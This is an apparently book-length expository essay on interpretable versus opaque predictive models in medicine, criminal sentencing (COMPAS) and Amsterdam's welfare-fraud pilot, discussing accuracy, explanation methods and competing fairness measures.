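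The test measured how well the model predicted deaths under the care hospitals usually gave. The hospital needed to know which patients would die if it sent them home, but the records had little evidence of this for asthmatics, because doctors rarely sent them home.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that accuracy can mislead even after a hospital starts using a model. In its hypothetical example, a cancer centre reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours therefore lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it better. They die sooner than before, but the model's predictions look as good as ever.

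The pneumonia model would probably have behaved differently. In the closest case that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, everyone used to get a helpful treatment, and the model then limits it to high-risk patients. Its accuracy falls because patients it scored as low risk start to die. Monitoring its accuracy would therefore have raised an alarm, but only after some of those patients had died.

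### A model made of curves

The model from 2015 is a generalised additive model with pairwise terms. Microsoft Research developed the best-known version, the explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls a leading example of a readable model. Logistic regression gives age a single weight, so every extra year has to add the same amount of risk. An additive model replaces the weight with a curve that can bend:

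log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here β₀ is a baseline, f_j is the curve for one input, such as age, and f_ij is a grid for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. The model converts the total to a probability as the dropout model does.

Training starts with every curve flat at zero. The program takes one input, say age, finds the split into a few age groups that best accounts for the model's current errors, and moves the age curve slightly up or down for each group. It then does the same for each of the other inputs, and repeats the whole cycle many times. Each step involves only one input, so all the small adjustments for age add up to a single curve. Next the program ranks pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they account for, and adds the best to the model. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs and so 1,035 pairs, of which the model kept 10. Caruana and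 colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the curves, and drew the variation between resamples as error bars.

They had records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | yes |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 | no |
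| LogitBoost (many small trees, added up) | 0.849 | no |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | yes |
| Additive model with 10 pairs | 0.858 | yes |

The last model was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

### Reading and editing the curves

A doctor reads the model by adding up the heights on its graphs. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk. The model itself adds these numbers to calculate the risk, so nobody needs a separate method to estimate them.

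The heart-rate curve also revealed a quirk in the records. It had a strange shape because every normal value had been entered as zero, so 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0 and nobody had one between 40 and 120. The age curve is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from 66 to 90, and has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the first jump reflects retirement and a change of health insurance, and whether the second is real.

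The asthma graph has two values, and the one for asthmatics is lower. The doctor can delete the graph or redraw it. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions as a whole. Suppose asthma took 0.3 off the score (an invented figure). The 86-year-old's risk would then be 24% with asthma and 30% without the graph. A doctor who thinks asthma is dangerous might set the value for asthmatics to +0.3, which gives 37%. But the doctor would be guessing at the right value, because the data contain so few asthmatics who didn't get intensive care.

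Two other graphs looked suspicious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The team in the 1990s hadn't recognised either problem, even though it also had readable models.

The curves are easy to overinterpret. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show only correlations, and that some of them depend on which other inputs the model has, like the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can have visibly different curves. For reasons like these, *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (John, 2025) urges caution about calling such models suitable for safety-critical uses.

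Deleting a graph may also leave much of the problem in place, because other inputs carry the same information. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) describes an explainable boosting machine trained to recognise which of 442,067 survey respondents had had a heart attack. The model detected 75% of the cases among women and 89% among men. Deleting every term that involved sex left a gap of about 4 percentage points. Editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex cut the gap to about 1 point, but separate thresholds for men and women worked just as well, including on an opaque model.

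Size is also a problem. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 3,956 inputs, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It matched the best opaque model (both had an AUC of 0.78), but it had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers examined only the six largest terms for each of three patients. This can explain a single prediction quite well, but it is a poor way to find another rule like the asthma one, which could be in any of the unexamined terms.

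### Rudin's case against explaining

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants models like this to replace post-hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* she argues that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of the regions that a network relied on in a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same.

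The first point holds for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but not for a single counterfactual, which anyone can check. A partly wrong explanation may also be good enough for some purposes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that doctors may work more accurately with a system they understand approximately. An explanation that was wrong for one pneumonia patient in ten could still have listed asthma as protective for most asthmatics, which would have been enough to alarm a doctor. Experiments are needed to show whether post-hoc methods actually find such faults.

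Her second argument is that people rarely need an opaque model. The *Rashomon set* for a dataset is all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. The name comes from a term that the statistician Leo Breiman used in 2001 for the many different models that fit the same data about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the set of models that perform about equally well should often be large. Many outcomes are noisy, so two people with identical records can fare differently. A very flexible model then fits accidents of the training data and does worse on new cases. Developers therefore have to use simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. Simple functions can also approximate complicated ones, as a smooth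 curve can follow the general course of a jagged one.

This makes it likely, but not certain, that a simple, accurate model exists, and finding it can take a lot of computation. But Rudin's practical evidence is quite strong. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models were just as accurate, and an additive one won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Engineers who could read the models helped to correct the data, which improved the predictions by more than 1%.

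She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only make organisations report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

On noisy health data, explainable boosting machines still seem to predict about as well as other models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on their heart-attack survey after removing an earlier heart-disease diagnosis and a chest scan, two inputs that are often consequences of a heart attack. The explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.8430, and the other nine ranged from 0.8395 to 0.8440. Removing the two inputs lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly ten times the difference between the best and worst models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports that the explainable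 boosting machine had the highest average AUC across 40 datasets, 0.919, compared with 0.917 for two leading boosted-tree methods.

Readable models can perform very differently from one another. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.36, a single decision tree 0.93 and boosted trees 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Additive models can't represent an effect that depends on many inputs at once, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose accuracy where such effects dominate.

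The latest results on tabular data in general are less favourable to Rudin. The public benchmark *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo rating, as in chess. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, autumn 2026) reports ratings of 1,254 for the explainable boosting machine, 1,400 for the boosted-tree method CatBoost, and 1,957 for the leader. The leader is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on many tables so that it can make predictions for a new one without further training. By these ratings, the explainable boosting machine should beat CatBoost on about 30% of datasets and the leader on about 2%.

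Elo ratings are based on wins, regardless of margin, but the margins aren't trivial either. On an average dataset, the best method for that dataset has an error 21% lower than the explainable boosting machine's, 17% lower than CatBoost's and 4% lower than the overall leader's. If error means one minus the AUC, a 21% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.84, which is twice the gap between the neural networks and logistic regression on Caruana's dataset.

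So the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models, which had nearly disappeared, has returned on at least some tables. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems and can't make one. The benchmark doesn't separate noisy problems from clean ones, so it doesn't refute her claim, and two earlier foundation models gained nothing on the heart-attack survey. But a hospital can't assume that it would get the same result on its own data, so it has to compare the two kinds of model there, which is roughly what Rudin's weaker rule would require.

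Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate for images and text, where simple models are clearly less accurate. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little of the noise that can make a simple model competitive, and a single pixel means nothing without the others. The best counterexample in her earlier article is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It is about as accurate as the network it was based on. A person can see which parts it matched, but the similarity scores still come from a neural network that nobody can follow.

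### London's case for validation

The ethicist Alex John London objects to putting readability first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium works. They have also harmed patients by acting on plausible theories. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong. London thinks that when causes are so poorly understood, good testing matters more than a good explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease.

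Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, takes a similar view in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), and adds that readability can backfire. He cites an experiment in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. When the model misjudged an unusual apartment, people who could see its calculation were more likely to follow it than those who couldn't. On the other side, *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge of prejudice by pointing out that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. This matters because an accurate model won't save patients if doctors ignore it.

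London says that in the asthma case the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that a hospital could even have used it to find patients who needed more than standard care. Using it to decide whom to admit would have been a mistake. He wants regulators to approve each model only for a specific decision, after trials that compare it with standard care and measure what happens to patients.

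This diagnosis seems right. But somebody still has to notice that the data don't fit the decision, and in the 1990s people noticed because they could read the rule.

### Would a trial have caught it?

A trial might not reveal the harm to asthmatics. In an invented example, the model decides admissions for 1,000 patients and doctors decide for another 1,000. A tenth of each group has asthma. Under the doctors, 5 of the 100 asthmatics die, and under the model 15 do. If deaths among the other patients are equal, the totals might be about 109 under the doctors and 119 under the model. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, so the overall result would look inconclusive. If the model also spared some healthier patients an infection in hospital, the model might even look better than the doctors.

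The result for asthmatics alone, 15 deaths against 5, would probably stand out. But the researchers would have had to plan to count asthmatics separately, which they would do only if they already suspected a problem. The trial would also have caused about ten extra deaths to find a problem that a doctor could see by reading one line of a rule list.

Researchers can also test an opaque model without a trial. The hospital could have run the network for a few months without acting on its predictions, then looked at the patients it would have sent home but doctors put in intensive care. Or the researchers could have entered each test patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and seen asthma lower the risk score. With only 46 inputs, they could have tested every one this way fairly quickly. Neither test requires anyone to follow the network's calculation, so a readable model wasn't strictly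 necessary for finding this fault. It did make the fault easier to find, and reading its curves might also turn up patterns that nobody had thought to test.

All of these methods except the trial depend on somebody who knows that asthma makes pneumonia worse. The records alone don't show that the asthma rule is wrong and that the cancer rule, which says that cancer raises the risk, is right. A reader without medical knowledge would have accepted both, just as officials can read every line of a welfare-fraud model and still have an unfair one. London's worry that people will mistake an interpretable model's associations for causes applies to such a reader. Even experts can only suspect a problem from a curve. To find out whether chest pain is another case like asthma, somebody would have to look up how hospitals treated patients who had it.

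## COMPAS: judging the fairness of a secret risk score

COMPAS is a program that courts and prisons across the United States have used to predict whether people will commit further crimes. Its formula may well be simpler than Caruana's pneumonia model, whose curves anyone could read, but the company that sells COMPAS, Northpointe (now trading as equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret. In 2016 journalists showed, without seeing the formula, that the program's mistakes fell much more heavily on Black defendants than on white ones.

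An official fills in a COMPAS questionnaire from a person's criminal file and an interview. The program then produces scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of any new crime and one for the risk of a violent one. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce the company's formula for the violence score. With a separate symbol for each weight, it reads:

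raw score = −w₁ × (age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (vocation and education) + w₅ × (history of noncompliance)

Each of the last three inputs combines the answers to several questions. The program turns the raw score into a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with other people's scores. Northpointe hasn't published the weights or how it combines the answers. Müller would call this opacity shallow, since the company could explain any score but chooses not to. As Rudin and colleagues point out, COMPAS came out of years of sociological research. It isn't a product of modern machine learning, but the dispute about its fairness applies equally to models that learn their weights from data.

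### A defendant who couldn't check the calculation

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The report also warned that the scores weren't meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

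Loomis appealed, arguing in part that the use of a secret formula violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report, including his 12 earlier arrests, and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. He couldn't see how the program weighed the answers, but neither could the sentencing judge, so the judge hadn't used information withheld only from Loomis. The judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

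The court restricted the use of the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports must also carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret and that some studies suggest the scores may wrongly rate minority offenders as higher risk.

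This is close to the arrangement that Buijsman accepts, in which an official consults an opaque model but can justify the decision without it. It works only if the judge can tell how much weight to give the score, and the warnings do little to help with that. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding had been a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. They had also refused a brief from Northpointe, though "the court needed all the help it could get".

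### ProPublica counts the errors

Seven weeks before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where judges used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the journalists used Florida's open-records laws to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, then matched them by name and date of birth with public criminal records. They counted people as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and other minor violations.

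For the main comparison they kept 7,214 people with enough follow-up, and counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk. These are the results for Black and white defendants:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |

Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 out of 1,795 had a higher score, a false-positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. Low scores for people who did reoffend were more common among white defendants, with a false-negative rate of 48%, compared with 28% for Black defendants.

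Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because its scores meant the same thing for both groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical argument against judging fairness by false-positive rates, quotes the company as saying that "a given COMPAS score translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism" whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own table supports this fairly well. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also sided with Northpointe in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, blaming ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics.

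ProPublica checked 400 of its matches and found nearly 4% of them wrong, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important error in the two-year datasets. The exact percentages deserve some caution because of these errors. But ProPublica and Northpointe would have disagreed even without them, because each used a different measure of fairness.

### Why both sides can be right

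Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two measures are connected. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people with a higher score who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. Then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. Suppose that in a group of 1,000, half reoffend, the false-negative rate is 0.4, and the PPV is 0.6. The program gives a higher score to 60% of the 500 who reoffend, which is 300 people. Because the PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone with a higher score, so 200 people who don't reoffend also get one. The false-positive rate is therefore 200 out of 500, or 40%.

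In a second group of 1,000, 30% reoffend and the other two numbers stay the same. The program gives a higher score to 180 of the 300 who reoffend. They are again 60% of the people with a higher score, so there are 120 false positives. That is only 17% of the 700 people who don't reoffend. A higher score is right equally often in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each, yet people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a higher score if they are in the first group.

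If the first group's false-positive rate were also lowered to 17%, with the same false-negative rate, the program could have only about 86 false positives in that group. Then 78% of the people with a higher score in that group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the other, so the score would no longer mean the same thing for both groups.

In Broward County the reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Because these rates differ, a score that means the same for both groups can't also give them equal false-positive and false-negative rates. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), the only exceptions are when the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program never produces a false positive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a similar result in 2016. The later version of *Fair prediction with disparate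 impact* (2017) finds unequal error rates across the whole range of cutoffs, so the disparity doesn't come from the cutoff ProPublica chose.

### Which measure should count

*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) points out that each measure of fairness serves somebody's interests. A judge who sees a score of 7 wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who won't reoffend cares much more about the chance of getting that score by mistake, and about whether that chance is the same for people of other races.

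How much the mistakes matter depends on what officials do with the scores. Suppose a hypothetical policy added a year in jail for anyone scored as higher-risk. By Chouldechova's calculation, the average difference in jail time between Black and white defendants who wouldn't have reoffended would be one year multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, the Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average. If a higher-risk score led to a place on a training course instead, the same disparity could benefit Black defendants.

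Equalising the false-positive rates can make the scores worse, though. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that a developer can lower the rate for Black defendants by ignoring information that separates the risky ones from the safe ones. In its example, the rates became equal when the scores for Black defendants had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing, which is no improvement for the people the change was supposed to help. The false-positive rate is therefore a poor target for a developer, but an unequal rate can still be a good reason to ask what harm the scores are doing.

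Both measures also count a new arrest as proof of reoffending. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object that reliable figures exist only for whom the police arrest, not for who commits crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the 51% reflects policing, and a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating how dangerous Black defendants are. They also found that common prediction models worsened the racial bias in ProPublica's records, and argue that this bias can be corrected without losing any accuracy that matters.

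Explaining the formula would settle none of this. The error rates depend on the people the program scores as well as on its weights, so nobody could work out 45% and 23% from the weights alone. Someone who knew every weight would still have to decide whether it matters more that scores mean the same thing for both groups or that error rates are equal. To find the disparity, ProPublica needed the scores, the defendants' races and their later arrests, but not an explanation of the formula or the ability to run the program.

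### What secrecy did prevent

The journalists couldn't find out what caused the disparity. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe told them the basics of its formula before publication, including that it took account of education and employment, but didn't disclose the specific calculations. So ProPublica tried to work out the role of race by fitting a logistic regression that used race, sex, age, criminal record and later reoffending to predict who got a higher score. It calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants who were alike in the other respects.

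Rudin and colleagues think this result comes from a mistake about age. The regression sorted people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. To see how COMPAS treats age, they looked at people of each age who had no known criminal history before their current arrest. These people should have the lowest scores for their age, so any difference between those scores should come from age alone. According to Northpointe's formula, the lowest scores should fall by the same amount with each year of age. Instead, the violence score fell by about 0.2 a year up to age 22, by 0.07 a year until the mid-thirties, and by less after that.

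By this estimate, an 18-year-old's raw violence score is about 0.9 higher than that of an otherwise identical 24-year-old, but the regression treats both as "under 25". If the Black defendants in an age group tend to be younger than the white ones, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own estimate of the age effect from the general score, then tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

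That conclusion is also uncertain. A small average gain in accuracy doesn't rule out a real difference for some people, and the researchers had none of the 22 answers about work, education and drug use that go into the two scores. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could check their reconstruction. Two teams used much the same records but reached opposite conclusions about race, and nobody outside the company can tell which is right, though the question would be fairly easy to settle with the formula.

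Secrecy also hides mistakes in individual cases. Rudin and colleagues found that a man with 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible violence score. An outsider can't tell whether someone mistyped an answer or left out part of his record, or whether the formula gives past violence very little weight. With more than 100 questions per person, even a 1% rate of typing errors would put a mistake on most forms.

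An earlier version of the article, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), describes what such a mistake can do. A parole board turned down a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez, whose COMPAS score was based on a wrong answer. He noticed the error only afterwards, and then couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. The Wisconsin justices had thought it important that Loomis could check his answers, but finding a wrong answer didn't help Rodríguez, because he also needed to know what difference it made. Northpointe could have shown him that without disclosing the whole formula, by running the program again with the correct answer and giving him the new score, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

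### Short models that predict about as well

The secrecy of COMPAS would be easier to defend if nobody else could match its predictions. About 65% of them are right, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compare to the accuracy of people with no expertise in criminal justice. That comparison comes from a 2018 article by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who also found that a simple model matched COMPAS using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Justice Abrahamson had already cited a study in which four facts predicted as well as COMPAS: sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests.

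equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* complained that Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of these concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. It also objected that they had no independent sample to confirm their results. The first complaint seems fair, but it hardly helps the company. If the risk score uses only a few inputs, there is even less reason to expect it to beat a formula that anyone could write down.

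Rudin's earlier article on black boxes gives an even shorter example. CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced a list of three rules from the Broward County data. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin and colleagues report that models like this are as accurate as opaque ones for this task, and that a judge could memorise them.

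Loomis could have checked a rule list himself, and Rodríguez could have shown at once whether a wrong answer mattered. A typing error would also be easier to spot among three facts than among a hundred. But Chouldechova's formula applies to readable models too, because it holds for any way of sorting people into two categories. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They argue that transparency is itself a kind of fairness, because people deserve to see and dispute the reasoning that decides their freedom. That is a good argument for publishing the scoring formula, but it doesn't show that the formula will treat racial groups equally.

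### Do explanations reveal discrimination?

ProPublica's regression was itself a post-hoc explanation, a readable model that the journalists fitted to an opaque model's outputs. It is also the part of their work that has held up worst. Rudin and colleagues also object to the error rates, which don't account for differences in age and criminal record. But this is an argument about whether the disparity in the table is unfair, not about whether it exists.

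Newer explanation methods have a similar difficulty. COMPAS doesn't ask about race, so a method that divides the score among the program's inputs gives race no share. That doesn't show the score is fair, because other inputs, such as arrests, can differ between racial groups. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), by Luca Deck and colleagues, reviewed 175 articles that credited explanations with making models fairer. It found that the claims were often vague, left the kind of fairness unspecified, or exaggerated what the methods could do.

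Explanations can also mislead by design. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can build a discriminatory model that looks harmless under LIME and SHAP. In 2025 Huang and Hooker showed something similar for models that predict insurance claims, using a popular kind of plot that shows how the average prediction changes with one input, such as the driver's age. After they modified a model, its plot looked neutral on age, but its predictions for real customers had hardly changed. This was possible because the plot partly reflects artificial customers with combinations of features that almost no real person has. Huang and Hooker advise companies to compare actual results for real groups of customers, which is essentially what ProPublica did.

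Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post-hoc explanation methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly. They also argue that outcome tests can miss unfair reasoning. In their example, a bank approves two applicants who are identical except for their group, but its model counts debt more heavily against one of them. Because both get the loan, comparing approvals doesn't reveal the difference. This is a real limitation, though an auditor who can run the model could change only the applicant's group and see whether the score changes.

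Explanations are more useful after somebody has measured a disparity and wants to know where it comes from. Suppose an invented score adds 0.3 for each earlier arrest, subtracts 0.05 for each year of age, and adds 0.5 for unemployment. Members of one group average 4 earlier arrests and 28 years of age, and 50% are unemployed. Members of the other group average 3 earlier arrests and 34 years of age, and 30% are unemployed. The first group's average score is 0.7 higher, and this gap divides exactly into 0.3 from arrests, 0.3 from age and 0.1 from unemployment.

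Shapley values can do the same for an opaque model. If both groups are compared with the same reference person, the differences between the groups' average Shapley values add up to the gap. The division is harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. Researchers have also tested how doctors act on such explanations.

In the invented example, officials who think it wrong to punish unemployment now know that removing it from the score would close only a seventh of the gap. They would still have to recount the errors afterwards, because a smaller gap in average scores doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in false-positive rates. Arrests are harder to judge, because some of that 0.3 may come from differences in behaviour and some from differences in policing. Officials would need evidence about the police to separate the two.

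## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: readable but biased

Unlike Northpointe, which kept the COMPAS formula secret, the city of Amsterdam was largely open about Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud. The city chose a model that people can read, tested it for bias, and gave the code and documents to journalists who asked for them. When the model scored real applicants in 2023, the city still couldn't rule out discrimination, and it dropped the project.

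Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems, worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw to reconstruct what happened. Their story appears as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests behind the story.

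### Fifteen inputs

A caseworker reads every welfare application in Amsterdam and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. According to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The model was supposed to replace the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted it to flag fewer applications, a larger share of which would contain real errors, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

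Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because an earlier national algorithm had played a part in a scandal in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. So the city chose an explainable boosting machine over more opaque alternatives, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts. This is a version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to pneumonia records. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers also tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

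The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. City staff had judged more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with foreigners' paperwork, the model would have learned to do the same. A test based on their judgements would then have counted some of the model's mistakes as correct. COMPAS has the same problem with arrest records.

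### The clients' council objects

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff presented it to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, explaining the model's data, its inputs and how it would change the handling of applications. The council advised the city in March 2022 to abandon the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, one reason was that treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory. The developers responded by removing that and other potentially discriminatory inputs.

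The council also objected that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Explaining the model better couldn't have answered that objection, which was about whether the city should score applicants at all.

### The first test and the repair

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city then calculated the share of all people in each group whom the model had wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

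The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it, a relative difference of about 30%. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Dutch citizens fared worse on a different measure, the share of flags that were wrong, which was 40% for them and 33% for non-citizens. The city had to choose between incompatible measures of fairness, as the two sides in the COMPAS dispute had to.

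The city also checked its own caseworkers for bias, which few governments do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals.

To repair the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the records contain 500 people with a Western nationality, 200 of them investigation-worthy, and 500 with a non-Western one, 300 of them investigation-worthy. The developers can count each of the 200 as 1.25 cases and each of the 300 as 0.83, so that both groups have a weighted total of 250. They adjust each group's remaining cases in the opposite direction. The weighted data then has no overall link between nationality and being investigation-worthy, so the model is less likely to use other inputs as substitutes for nationality. The developers need to know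 everyone's nationality to do this, even though the finished model never receives it.

This worked on the test data. The model now wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications worth checking. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and Lighthouse later found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights researcher who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

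### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the model on live applications. Çapkurt (2025) reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, based on the city's evaluations, that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. The application form told people about the model and let them opt out, but nobody did.

The disparities came back the other way round:

| | By sex, more often wrongly flagged | By nationality, more often wrongly flagged |
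|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | women | Dutch |
| First model, test data | men (by 14%) | non-Dutch (by 30%) |
| Reweighted model, test data | men | nearly equal |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | women (by 22%) | Dutch |

The pilot was small, so these results are less certain than they look. Suppose that about half of the 408 flags were wrong, and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A gap of 22% would then mean about 110 wrongly flagged women and 90 wrongly flagged men. A model equally likely to wrongly flag a man or a woman would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in six. The city's finding that the bias analysis was inconclusive seems to fit these numbers better than Lighthouse's verdict that the model was biased. The nearly twofold gap in the first test is probably harder to explain by chance.

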